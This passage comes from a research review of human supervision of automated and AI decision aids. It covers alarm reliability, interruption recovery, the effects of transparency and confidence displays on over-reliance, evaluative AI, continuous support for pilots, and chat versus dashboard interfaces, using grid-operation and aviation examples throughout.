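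False alarms can be extremely common. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not handle 67% of them, and considered 83% false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and intensive-care nurses may face 350 alarms per bed per day. Conklin and colleagues also cite hospital research that found a "cry-wolf" effect, in which staff exposed to so many false alarms respond more slowly to real events.

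The pilots who shut down a healthy engine did the opposite, probably because engine-fire messages are rare and usually true. People seem to learn roughly how reliable an alarm is. Removing most false alarms should therefore make operators respond faster, but also make them more easily misled by the remaining ones.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Take the operator who receives 144 contingency results in a shift, one of which contains a new problem. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an alarm sounds for 95% of real problems and 5% of harmless results. In an average shift, it will sound 0.95 times for a real problem and 0.05 × 143 = 7.15 times for harmless results, so only 12% of the alarms are real.

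A graded alarm deals with this by showing how likely the danger is. The same detector could label its strongest evidence "likely" and the rest "possible":

| Signal | Share of real problems | Share of harmless results | Signals per shift | Chance that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 95% | 5% | 8.1 | 12% |
| Graded: "likely" | 70% | 0.5% | 1.4 | 49% |
| Graded: "possible" | 25% | 4.5% | 6.7 | 4% |
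| Silence | 5% | 95% | 135.9 | 0.04% |

The detector is no better than before, but the operator now knows which alarm to deal with first. Operators may learn to ignore "possible" alarms, since 26 out of 27 are false. If they do, they will miss a quarter of all real problems. With the costs used earlier, investigating a "possible" alarm is still worthwhile, because it costs 4 and saves about 6 on average.

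Checking a result when no alarm has sounded would reduce the expected loss by only 0.06, so it isn't worthwhile unless missing a problem would cause a loss of about 13,600 instead of 200. A regional blackout might well be that much worse than an ordinary overload, so operators may need to check the few results that could lead to one even if no alarm has sounded.

Conklin and colleagues propose a different solution for submarines, where alerts about a hidden intrusion and outdated printer firmware can appear in the same list. Their software would estimate how busy the crew is from the boat's own data, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and hold back minor alerts when the crew is busy. They acknowledge that this could make the crew complacent, so they would have the crew periodically review a sample of the withheld alerts, partly so that the system's reliability does not seem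 constant. The idea follows sensibly from the 1993 result, but nobody has yet tested whether the boat's data predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

### Coming back after an interruption

An operator returning from a two-minute phone call has to find out what changed during the call. Van der Kleij and colleagues studied this with 22 students and a simulated dynamic positioning system, which uses a ship's thrusters to hold it in place. The students monitored nine values, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to detaching the ship.

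In half of the twelve scenarios, the students spent the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated attention task. In half, a large arrow appeared beside any value that had risen or fallen significantly. The arrows were information-only output. Van der Kleij and colleagues found:

| Condition | Correct responses | Time to a correct response | Rated workload (0–150) | Self-rated awareness |
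|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 | 64% |
| No interruption, with arrows | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 | 64% |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 | 59% |
| Interruption, with arrows | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 | 65% |

After an interruption, the arrows restored accuracy almost completely. They saved little time, and even that gain is uncertain because it was significant only on a one-tailed test. They probably saved so little time because people have to remember what they were doing before they find out what has changed, and the arrows helped only with the second step.

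Without an interruption, the arrows had no benefit. Accuracy was ten points lower with them, possibly by chance, though the extra marks on the screen may have got in the way. This is a reason to show such support only when an operator returns to the task, if the software can detect the return.

The awareness scores deserve less weight than the accuracy scores because they are self-ratings. The arrows also always marked changes correctly, so the experiment did not test how students would respond if one were missing. An interrupted student would have had little chance of noticing the omission because they had not seen the earlier value. Support for regaining awareness can therefore lead operators to rely on the absence of a marker as a sign that nothing has changed.

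Another approach is to show the operator what happened. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a design by Scott and colleagues that gives people supervising several drones either a short replay of recent events or a timeline with bookmarks. A replay could help operators recall both the situation they left and what has changed since, but they may not have time to watch it in an emergency.

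### Does reliance on AI grow with use?

Most of the evidence on complacency comes from older automation with fixed rules. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that this evidence still applies to AI, because AI makes familiar problems such as lost awareness more severe without changing their basic structure. Their argument is theoretical, but an experiment in Zhang's dissertation gives it some support.

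In Zhang's study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and decided, with help from an AI system, the profession of the person described in each. One group read all 50 in a single session. The other read five in each of ten sessions, at times they chose, at least an hour apart. Zhang expected the short sessions to keep people fresher.

In both groups, people agreed with the AI more often as they went on, accepted more of its wrong answers, and took less time over each decision. Practice could explain the faster decisions, but it should also have made people better at spotting wrong answers. Over-reliance seems able to grow even without a long, tiring session, perhaps simply because people get used to the AI. However, participants saw only five biographies at a time, had no professional training, and had little to lose, so the findings may not apply to trained operators over a year of shifts.

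Conklin and colleagues describe more encouraging evidence from Singh and colleagues (2025), who followed analysts using language models in a live security operations centre over a longer period. The analysts mostly used the models to make sense of alerts and gather context, and made the final decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues recommend that such tools present evidence instead of recommendations. But analysts who make every final decision can still rely on summaries they no longer check.

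## Does showing the system's reasoning help operators catch its errors?

In experiments, people who see the software's reasoning usually accept more of its correct advice, often faster and with less effort, but they rarely reject more of its wrong advice. This kind of transparency is the most common proposal for keeping the benefits of a recommendation while making its errors easier to catch. The rationale is that operators who can see how the software arrived at its advice should notice when one of the steps is wrong.

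### Three levels of transparency

About half of the experiments on transparency up to 2021 used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels resemble Endsley's, but they describe what the display shows about the software, not what the operator knows. For the recommendation about Line A, a display might contain the following:

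| Level | What it shows | Line A display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's goal and proposed action | Keep Line A within its rating if Line B fails. Raise the city plant by 110 MW and lower the northern stations by the same amount. |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Line A carries 288 MW. If B fails, half of its 320 MW moves to A, which makes 448 MW (112%). Lines C and D are in service. |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | After the shift, losing B would load A to 98%, give or take 3 points. By 5:30 p.m. the figure would reach about 104%. |

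Each level includes the ones before it. The third is useful here even when the system has made no error. The shift lowers Line A's forecast peak load from 118% to 104%, so the operator learns that the line will need more relief within two hours, which the recommendation alone didn't show.

Suppose again that Line C is out for repairs and the computer model still treats it as connected. Level 1 gives the operator nothing to check. Level 2 exposes the mistake, but only because the display lists the lines that the calculation counts as in service. If it showed only the arithmetic, every step would follow from the one before and the answer would still be wrong. Level 3 could even mislead the operator, because its stated range of 95% to 101% allows for changes in demand but not for an error in the model. The true load after the shift would be 103.5%. Catching this error depends mainly on whether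 the display includes the faulty assumption, whatever its level.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes an early test of the model, run by Mercado and colleagues (2016). Participants defended a base with several unmanned vehicles on land, in the air and at sea. Software proposed plans, and participants chose the one they thought best. The first display gave only basic information about the plan, the second added the reasons for it, and the third added projections and their uncertainty. When the display was more transparent, participants accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Their workload did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on response time.

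Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a simpler task. In each mission, participants choose which of two unmanned vehicles should search an area. They compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and the importance of each factor varies between missions. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as a thunderstorm, change these figures. Software recommends one of the vehicles, but it is sometimes wrong because it has overlooked a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect.

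The fullest display in these experiments has a bar for each figure, a symbol for every hazard the software considered, and the amount each hazard added or subtracted. Participants can catch an error by noticing that a thunderstorm on the map has no symbol on the bar. The task is easier than the Line C case in one respect, because the correct information is always on the same screen.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people each completed 120 missions. Some saw the full display, and others saw the software's final scores without the hazards behind them. The software was correct on either 65% or 90% of missions.

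In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students completed 200 missions with software that was right 75% of the time. They saw the full display for half of the missions and only how heavily the software weighted each figure for the other half. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students used similar displays with software that was right 80% of the time.

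The effects of moving to the fuller display were as follows:

| | Mercado and colleagues | Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting right advice | Rose | Rose from 88% to 94% | Rose | Rose from 88% to 92% |
| Rejecting wrong advice | Rose | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
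| Decision time | No clear change | Fell from 18.0 to 13.5 s | Fell | No significant change |
| Workload | No clear change | Fell from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 | Fell | Not compared |

The 94% in the 2023 experiment reflects strict scoring, since participants had to choose the right vehicle and also judge correctly whether the software's information was accurate. The fuller display therefore seems to have helped people understand why advice was right, as well as persuading them to accept it. It also removed a disadvantage of the less reliable software. People with the sparser display made worse use of that software's advice than of the more reliable software's, even when the advice was right.

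The results for wrong advice are much weaker. With the full display, which showed the evidence against the wrong recommendations, participants rejected 76% of those from the less reliable software but only 65% of those from the more reliable software. With the sparser display, they rejected 67% of the wrong recommendations from the more reliable software.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft can still say that transparency made people use automation more accurately, because d′ rose. Like the single scores for appropriate reliance discussed earlier, d′ can rise without anyone catching more errors. Suppose people accept 80% of right advice and reject 70% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.37. If an explanation leads them to accept 90% of right advice but reject no more of the wrong advice, d′ rises to 1.81 even though they still follow 30% of wrong advice.

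Explanations also do not protect people from the effects of time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. The shorter limit made them less accurate and raised their workload. More transparency improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. An operator facing a cascade would probably have the same difficulty, since reading an explanation also takes time.

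Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments and also found mixed results. Situation awareness improved in some and did not change in others. Workload rose in only two, in one case apparently because the explanation added a lot of text to read. Performance improved more consistently when people responded to proposals or supervised automation than when they only watched it. The review reports the direction of each result but does not pool effect sizes, so it gives no estimate of how much an operator would gain. Twelve of the experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task.

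### The same information with and without a recommendation

Most explanations accompany a recommendation, so it is hard to tell whether people benefit from the recommendation, the information or the combination. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the recommendation from the information in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They expected that information might help more without a recommendation, because people would have to think for themselves.

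Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group had only the map, the hazards and the importance of each figure. A second group also saw the software's final scores, and a third saw how it had calculated them. The software made errors in this information whether or not it gave a recommendation. Its recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. After each choice, students in the second and third groups had to say whether the information was accurate.

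Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85% to 89%. Among students with a recommendation, those who had the extra information chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it. Among students without a recommendation, those who had the extra information chose correctly 86% of the time, no better than those who lacked it.

Decision time and workload depended on how much the software explained. Students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds with only the final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. Workload was also lower with the full calculation (52.9) than with the scores alone (59.3). Showing a score without its calculation may be the worst option, because people who want to check the score have to reconstruct the calculation themselves. Recommendations saved a little over a second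 per decision but did not change workload.

Students judged the accuracy of the information slightly better without a recommendation (94%) than with one (93%). The difference is significant (*p* = .04) but amounts to about half a mission in 60. Gegoff and colleagues infer that students examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. This fits with the finding that the extra information raised workload significantly only when there was no recommendation. However, the researchers did not track students' eyes, so they do not know how long anyone looked at the information. Students also had to judge the information after every mission, which may have made them all read it more carefully than usual and could have hidden a larger difference.

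The finding that information helps only alongside a recommendation is also tentative. The benefit of information was significant with recommendations and not significant without them, but the difference between the two benefits was not significant (*p* = .28). The experiment does not establish that information helps more with a recommendation, though it also gives no support to the prediction that information would help more on its own.

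If the opposite is true, this may be because a recommendation gives people something specific to test. A student who prefers vehicle 1 and sees the software recommend vehicle 2 can look for the bar that explains the disagreement. Without a recommendation, nothing draws the student's attention to that bar.

Students with both kinds of help scored 91%, better than the recommendations alone (82.5%) or students with information alone (86%). This is appropriate reliance by Schemmer and colleagues' standard. But the 91% is an average over right and wrong advice, and wrong advice may still do more harm when people have both kinds of help than when they have information alone, as it did in Crocoll and Coury's aircraft identification experiment.

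### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

In several of the Australian experiments, people with the fuller display became more inclined to agree with the software in general. This was partly reasonable, because most of the software's advice was right and the display helped them see that. But it also means an explanation can raise trust in the software as a whole without helping people judge the particular case they are working on.

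A clear explanation makes checking easier, as the earlier calculation of its effort and benefits suggests. People may use the time this saves to finish sooner instead of checking more. In the 2023 experiment, participants decided fastest when the display was full and the software was reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants stopped examining the explanation closely, but acknowledge that some may have looked at it without understanding it.

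Operators can also accept an explanation instead of checking the recommendation themselves. When a display gave airline pilots more explanation of software's recommendations for where to divert an aircraft, they were less likely to verify the recommendations and explored fewer alternatives. This saves time if the explanation is sound, but an explanation based on the same bad data as the recommendation doesn't help the pilot judge whether the recommendation is right.

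Operators may also miss the many errors that come from information the software overlooked, because most explanations show only the information it considered. In the vehicle task, people had to notice a missing symbol, which is harder than noticing a wrong one. The Line A display has the same weakness if it leaves out the status of Line C. It might help to list measurements that conflict with the model, such as the zero flow on Line C, beside the reasons for the recommendation, although the software would first have to detect the conflict.

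The problem also occurs outside vehicle management. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes work by Kunar, Montana and Watson, who found that more transparent computer-aided detection made people's decisions worse in a visual search task.

One proposed remedy is to let people choose when to see the full explanation, in the hope that they will read what they asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 73 students and one with 88. Students requested the full explanation on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never requested it. Students requested it more often on missions they expected to be difficult, but not when a wrong answer would cost them more of their bonus.

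The choice did not make operators more accurate than a fixed display did, and it raised their workload in the first experiment. An operator's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to hidden errors, because a case like Line C looks routine. The same would apply to explanations that operators get by asking questions in conversation.

The fixed displays also gave weaker results in these two experiments than in the earlier ones, and the fuller display did not raise d′ in either. The first experiment mixed full and sparse displays from mission to mission, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people need steady practice with one display to learn to use it. But the second kept the displays in separate blocks, and there was still no gain. When the team pooled its experiments on this task, more transparency improved overall accuracy, shortened decisions and lowered workload. The benefit therefore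 seems real, but it does not appear consistently across experiments.

### When does a stated confidence help?

Software can also display its confidence in each recommendation. In the icing study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw a continually updated display of the software's confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But in an experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the 67 students who saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident did no better overall than the 64 who did not.

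The students used the labels. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. The gains and losses cancelled out. Labels showing low confidence made the students more suspicious but no better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

Low confidence meant different things in the two studies, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out. In the icing study, the software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by following confident advice and rejecting the rest. Some said they did this, which led them to reject the low-confidence advice that was right. In the vehicle experiment, the figures were 90% and 60%. When there are only two choices, someone with no other evidence should accept advice that is right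 60% of the time, so automatically rejecting it would lead to more errors.

Confidence of the second kind can still help if people have time to check only some of the advice. Suppose the software labels 50 recommendations high-confidence and 50 low-confidence, and is wrong on about 5 of the first group and 20 of the second. If checking always reveals an error, an operator who checks 20 recommendations at random will find about 5 errors, while one who checks 20 low-confidence recommendations will find about 8. The students had only one task and could examine every recommendation, so they had less need for help choosing which to check. Limited time for checking may also be why graded alarms helped in earlier experiments, where people had a second task to do at the same time.

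*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), which used a simplified ship collision-avoidance task, also found no benefit from confidence estimates. In its other experiment, people followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. Explaining the aid in advance also takes no time during an emergency. But because people complied more as they performed better, the improvement is not evidence that they caught more errors.

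A stated confidence is also only as reliable as the model that produces it. The software in the Line C case could report 95% confidence in its recommendation because its model treats the line as in service.

### Licensed crews and visible automation

Most experiments with nuclear operators test displays that show what automatic equipment is doing, whereas the student experiments test explanations of why software recommends one choice over another. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction in a full-scale simulator. One interface reported the automation's activity explicitly through graphics and verbal messages, and the other left operators to infer it.

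In the first experiment, explicit feedback had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together. The researchers used the results to draw up a list of design changes, and in the second experiment the feedback had a clear effect. These results suggest that transparency is not simply something a display either has or lacks.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) analyses three experiments with licensed crews. The first two are so similar to the pair from 2002 that they may be the same ones, so it would be unwise to count them as extra evidence. Both concerned local automation, such as controllers and protection systems for individual parts of the plant, and Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency helped the crews with this kind of automation.

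Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews rated their workload lower in both experiments, but their situation awareness improved only in the second. In the first, crews learned from the feedback what equipment had failed. In the second, some operators also heard why, and these were the operators who reported better awareness. This fits the idea that reasons help people understand a situation better than a list of events does, although the operators rated their own awareness.

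The third experiment tested automation that carried out procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up. Additional displays showed the automation's past and current actions, its alerts and its next steps. The displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or the crews' success in reaching their goals. With them, operators also detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information, possibly because they were following the automation instead of watching the plant. A grid operator could similarly miss a problem elsewhere while studying an explanation of the Line A recommendation.

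*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, argues that the evidence was too weak to guide the design of nuclear control rooms. Researchers who used Chen's model had put different information at the same level, sometimes within a single display. Results for workload and situation awareness were weak or inconsistent, and most of the research used military tasks. The later Australian experiments partly address the first objection, because they used much the same display and task throughout, but they do not address the objection about military tasks.

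The Idaho report also states clearly that hiding automation can be disastrous. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor made flight-control software push the aircraft's nose down. The cockpit did not show that this software was active, and the flight crew manual did not mention it. Pilots needed to know what the automation was doing, which is only the first level of Chen's model. The accidents strongly support providing that level of information, but they provide little evidence about whether a detailed explanation helps people reject bad advice.

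Skraaning and colleagues also point out that electronic stability control in cars saves thousands of lives a year without telling drivers how it corrects skids. Drivers have no decision to make about it, so an explanation would only distract them. But an operator who must approve a recommendation needs some way to judge it. Skraaning and colleagues recommend testing each design under realistic conditions because they know of no analysis that could replace such a test.

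## Do option sets, continuous information or conversation work better than one recommendation?

No alternative to the single recommendation has yet proved better across experiments. Several have reduced over-reliance in individual studies, but they often required more time or effort. Most of their designers object that a recommendation makes people reason backward, from a proposed answer to the evidence for it. They want people to reason forward, from the situation to their own answer.

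### Testing the operator's own ideas

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which software helps people test possible answers without choosing one for them. Miller compares two friends who give advice. One always offers an opinion and then defends it, while the other asks what you plan to do and points out reasons for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred the first friend.

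The software may begin by setting aside unlikely options. The person picks an option to examine, and the software lists the evidence on both sides. The person can then examine another option or compare two. In Miller's example, a doctor has a picture of a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights three, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma. The software then lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. An ordinary explanation would give only the reasons for the recommended diagnosis and against the others.

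An operator who first thinks of opening Line D to relieve Line A could ask for the evidence for and against that action alone. Opening Line D would reduce the load after losing Line B to 99% at no fuel cost, but a substation would lose its backup supply on an afternoon when thunderstorms are likely. This approach suits people who think of one plausible action and then test it, as the recognition-primed model describes. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003) that supports it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

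Experiments on evaluative AI have had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the first two controlled experiments, in which people used six features to sort houses into low, medium and high prices. People using evaluative AI made more accurate decisions and over-relied less than people who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they under-relied slightly more.

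Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group worked unaided, while others saw the software's estimate, the evidence on both sides, or both. A fifth group had two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against, the design closest to Miller's proposal. Their estimates were not significantly better, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

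Having to press buttons to request evidence may explain part of the disagreement, because the house-price experiments showed participants some evidence without a request. Students in the vehicle experiments also requested full explanations on fewer than half of their missions. But the income experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because each participant made only four estimates and their score depended heavily on luck.

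In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people 16-word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI output was right 70% of the time. Some people received a recommendation, with or without further help, and one group could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. However, people with recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme. Compared with unaided people, their criterion *c* was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with it. With evidence alone, *c* was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference.

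Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and want designers to keep people's standards of evidence stable. But unaided people were very reluctant to report a theme (*c* was about 1.16), so the recommendations may have corrected some excessive caution. The difference between a plain recommendation and evidence alone is also small, at 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The difference in time is clearer. People with evidence alone took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate.

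Miller accepts that evaluative AI will probably require more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. Choosing how to relieve Line A before the evening peak could fit that description, but reviewing new contingency results every five minutes does not.

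### Information before the emergency

Another approach supports operators during normal operation, so that they have already done some of the thinking when a problem arises. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* with airline pilots, who routinely keep a backup plan in mind during normal flight. In the "continuous support" version, a tablet showed a table of nearby airports with the runways, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each, but never recommended one. Throughout the flight, the software highlighted possible problems in yellow or red. When an emergency occurred, the pilot entered its type and the highlights changed to match. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might not matter normally but could be critical after an engine failure.

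A second version appeared only in an emergency, when it ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. A third combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency. The fourth, also available only in an emergency, was a plain table with no highlights or recommendations.

The 32 professional pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Eight used each version, and each pilot flew three scenarios alone in a simulator. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the software favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. Thirty pilots chose Charles de Gaulle and 31 chose Casablanca, so these scenarios provide little evidence about over-reliance.

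The third scenario tested whether pilots would rely too much on the software. A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the software's first recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. The software did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

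| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain table |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 s |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s |

Over-reliance was significantly higher with recommendations than with the plain table, which is good evidence that recommendations misled these pilots. There is only weak evidence that continuous support misled them less than recommendations did, because that difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.61).

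Half the pilots with continuous support still made a poor choice, and the highlights may be one reason. Berlin, a good alternative, had a slightly wet runway, which the software marked in red. Pilots with the plain table called the wet runway harmless or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even though they also considered the runway safe. Marking one fact as a problem can therefore push people toward a choice even when the output does not recommend an action.

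The clearest sign of forward reasoning came in the heart attack scenario, where pilots with continuous support had often already decided where they would go in an urgent case and could use a recommendation just to confirm their plan. Pilots with only recommendations had to check them from the beginning. Those with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = .07). Pilots with only recommendations were not significantly faster than those with continuous support in any scenario. After the Hamburg closure, which was not urgent, decision times were similar with all four versions.

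Timing started when a pilot opened the display or switched it to emergency mode, so these times leave out the preparation. That is reasonable if seconds matter most during the emergency, but preparation still takes time that an operator with other work may not have.

Preparation also helps only if it fits what happens. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept flying, and then had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but then needed a convenient airport near their destination. A grid operator who had planned for the loss of Line B would face a similar problem if a substation failed instead.

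In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they normally gather from several places. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, so their approval is a poor guide to which output might bias them.

### Showing the situation instead of explaining the algorithm

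Shared-context support shows people the situation information the software uses and asks them to judge it before they see the software's answer. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports a two-phase test of this support, with 90 members of the public in each phase. Participants played a mission commander deciding whether a probe should land on Mars. One group first saw three screens showing satellite positions, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. A second group saw the same screens and answered questions about them. A third group got neither the screens nor the questions.

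Everyone then studied six charts of the planned descent, made a first decision, saw the software's verdict and made a final decision. They did this for ten landings with no time limit. The software's verdict was always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second, when it failed under particular weather conditions.

When the software was always right, context improved people's first decisions, which matched the software's in roughly 80% to 95% of cases with context and 60% to 85% without it. But context didn't improve their final decisions. About 90% of these matched the software's in every group, because people without context switched to the right answer once they saw it.

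When the software was unreliable, people who had context agreed less often with its wrong verdicts (*p* < .001), although their agreement fell only toward 40%. They reported more effort and mental demand, but their trust in the software's abilities did not differ significantly from that of people without context.

The evidence about awareness is weaker. Srivastava and colleagues measured "shared situation awareness" by how often people's first decisions matched the software's, which works only while the software is right. In the second phase, they treated 60% agreement as the ideal. But someone who agreed with the software in a random 60% of cases would make the right decision only 52% of the time:

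0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The first term covers cases where the person agrees with the software and the software is right, and the second covers cases where the person disagrees and the software is wrong. First-decision agreement did not differ significantly between the groups in this phase.

The experiment also gave the groups different amounts of help. The software failed in certain weather, and only participants given context saw the weather. They also saw the software's judgement of the conditions, which was always right even when its recommendation was wrong. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of the study, adds that participants could tell when to trust the recommendation. That is less surprising given what their screens showed. The result still matters for design because it suggests that people can catch errors if the display includes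 the condition that causes them. In the Line C case, that would be the true status of the line.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared context with explanations in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*. They gave 180 people the same task, with software that was right 60% of the time. The explanation was one sentence naming two or three of the charts as reasons for the software's verdict. About 80% of final decisions were right when people had context, an explanation or both, against about 70% when they had neither. People who had only an explanation changed their answers to match the software slightly more often than those with context.

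That last difference is tentative, because the data for the context-only and no-help groups came from the earlier experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants across all four groups. A practical advantage of context is that designers can show it without knowing how the algorithm works, as long as they know what information the algorithm uses.

### Chat or dashboard?

A language model lets an operator ask "which failure would overload Line A?" instead of searching several screens for the answer. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared such a chatbot with a dashboard that gave access to the same simulated factory data. Each of the 134 participating industrial managers used one interface for three tasks of increasing complexity, the easiest of which was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's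 GPT-4o, released in 2024, so a current model might do better on the harder tasks.

| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly when averaged over the tasks. Chat was clearly faster only on the easiest task, and the paper's analyses gave conflicting results on whether the higher accuracy with chat on that task was statistically significant. Managers rated their workload lower with chat, but the estimated difference on the hardest task was less than half that on the easiest.

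A likely reason is that chat returns one answer at a time, so people must remember earlier answers or scroll back to compare them, while a dashboard keeps many values in view. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice with the dashboard could also have narrowed the gap.

Figliè and colleagues asked managers whether they would rely on the output but did not measure whether they did. Managers were no more willing to act on chat alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on chat if they could first verify it with another tool (*p* = .009). This is encouraging, but their answers may not predict what they would do when busy.

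The factory data also stopped at one fixed moment, so the experiment did not test how well each interface alerts operators to new problems. In a control room, a dashboard can show an operator a problem they were not looking for, but a chatbot that only answers questions cannot. This difference could matter more for supervisory control than a few seconds per question.

The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues measured reliance. Its chatbot and dashboard used the same methods to explain alerts, such as identifying which measurements had influenced a verdict and what would have changed it. A third group saw only the verdict. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not drone operators.

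| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Relative AI reliance (adopting right advice) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both explanation interfaces improved accuracy, but people using them also abandoned more of their own correct answers. People who reviewed the explanations through chat scored barely higher than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every AI verdict.

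Chat users rated the explanations slightly more useful than dashboard users did (4.10 against 3.90), and trust was almost identical (4.23 against 4.20), so these ratings alone would not have revealed the low self-reliance. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a fluent summary makes uncertainty less noticeable and encourages people to accept it without inspecting the measurements. This is plausible, but their significance tests compared all three groups at once, so they show that the form of explanation mattered, not that chat was worse than the dashboard.

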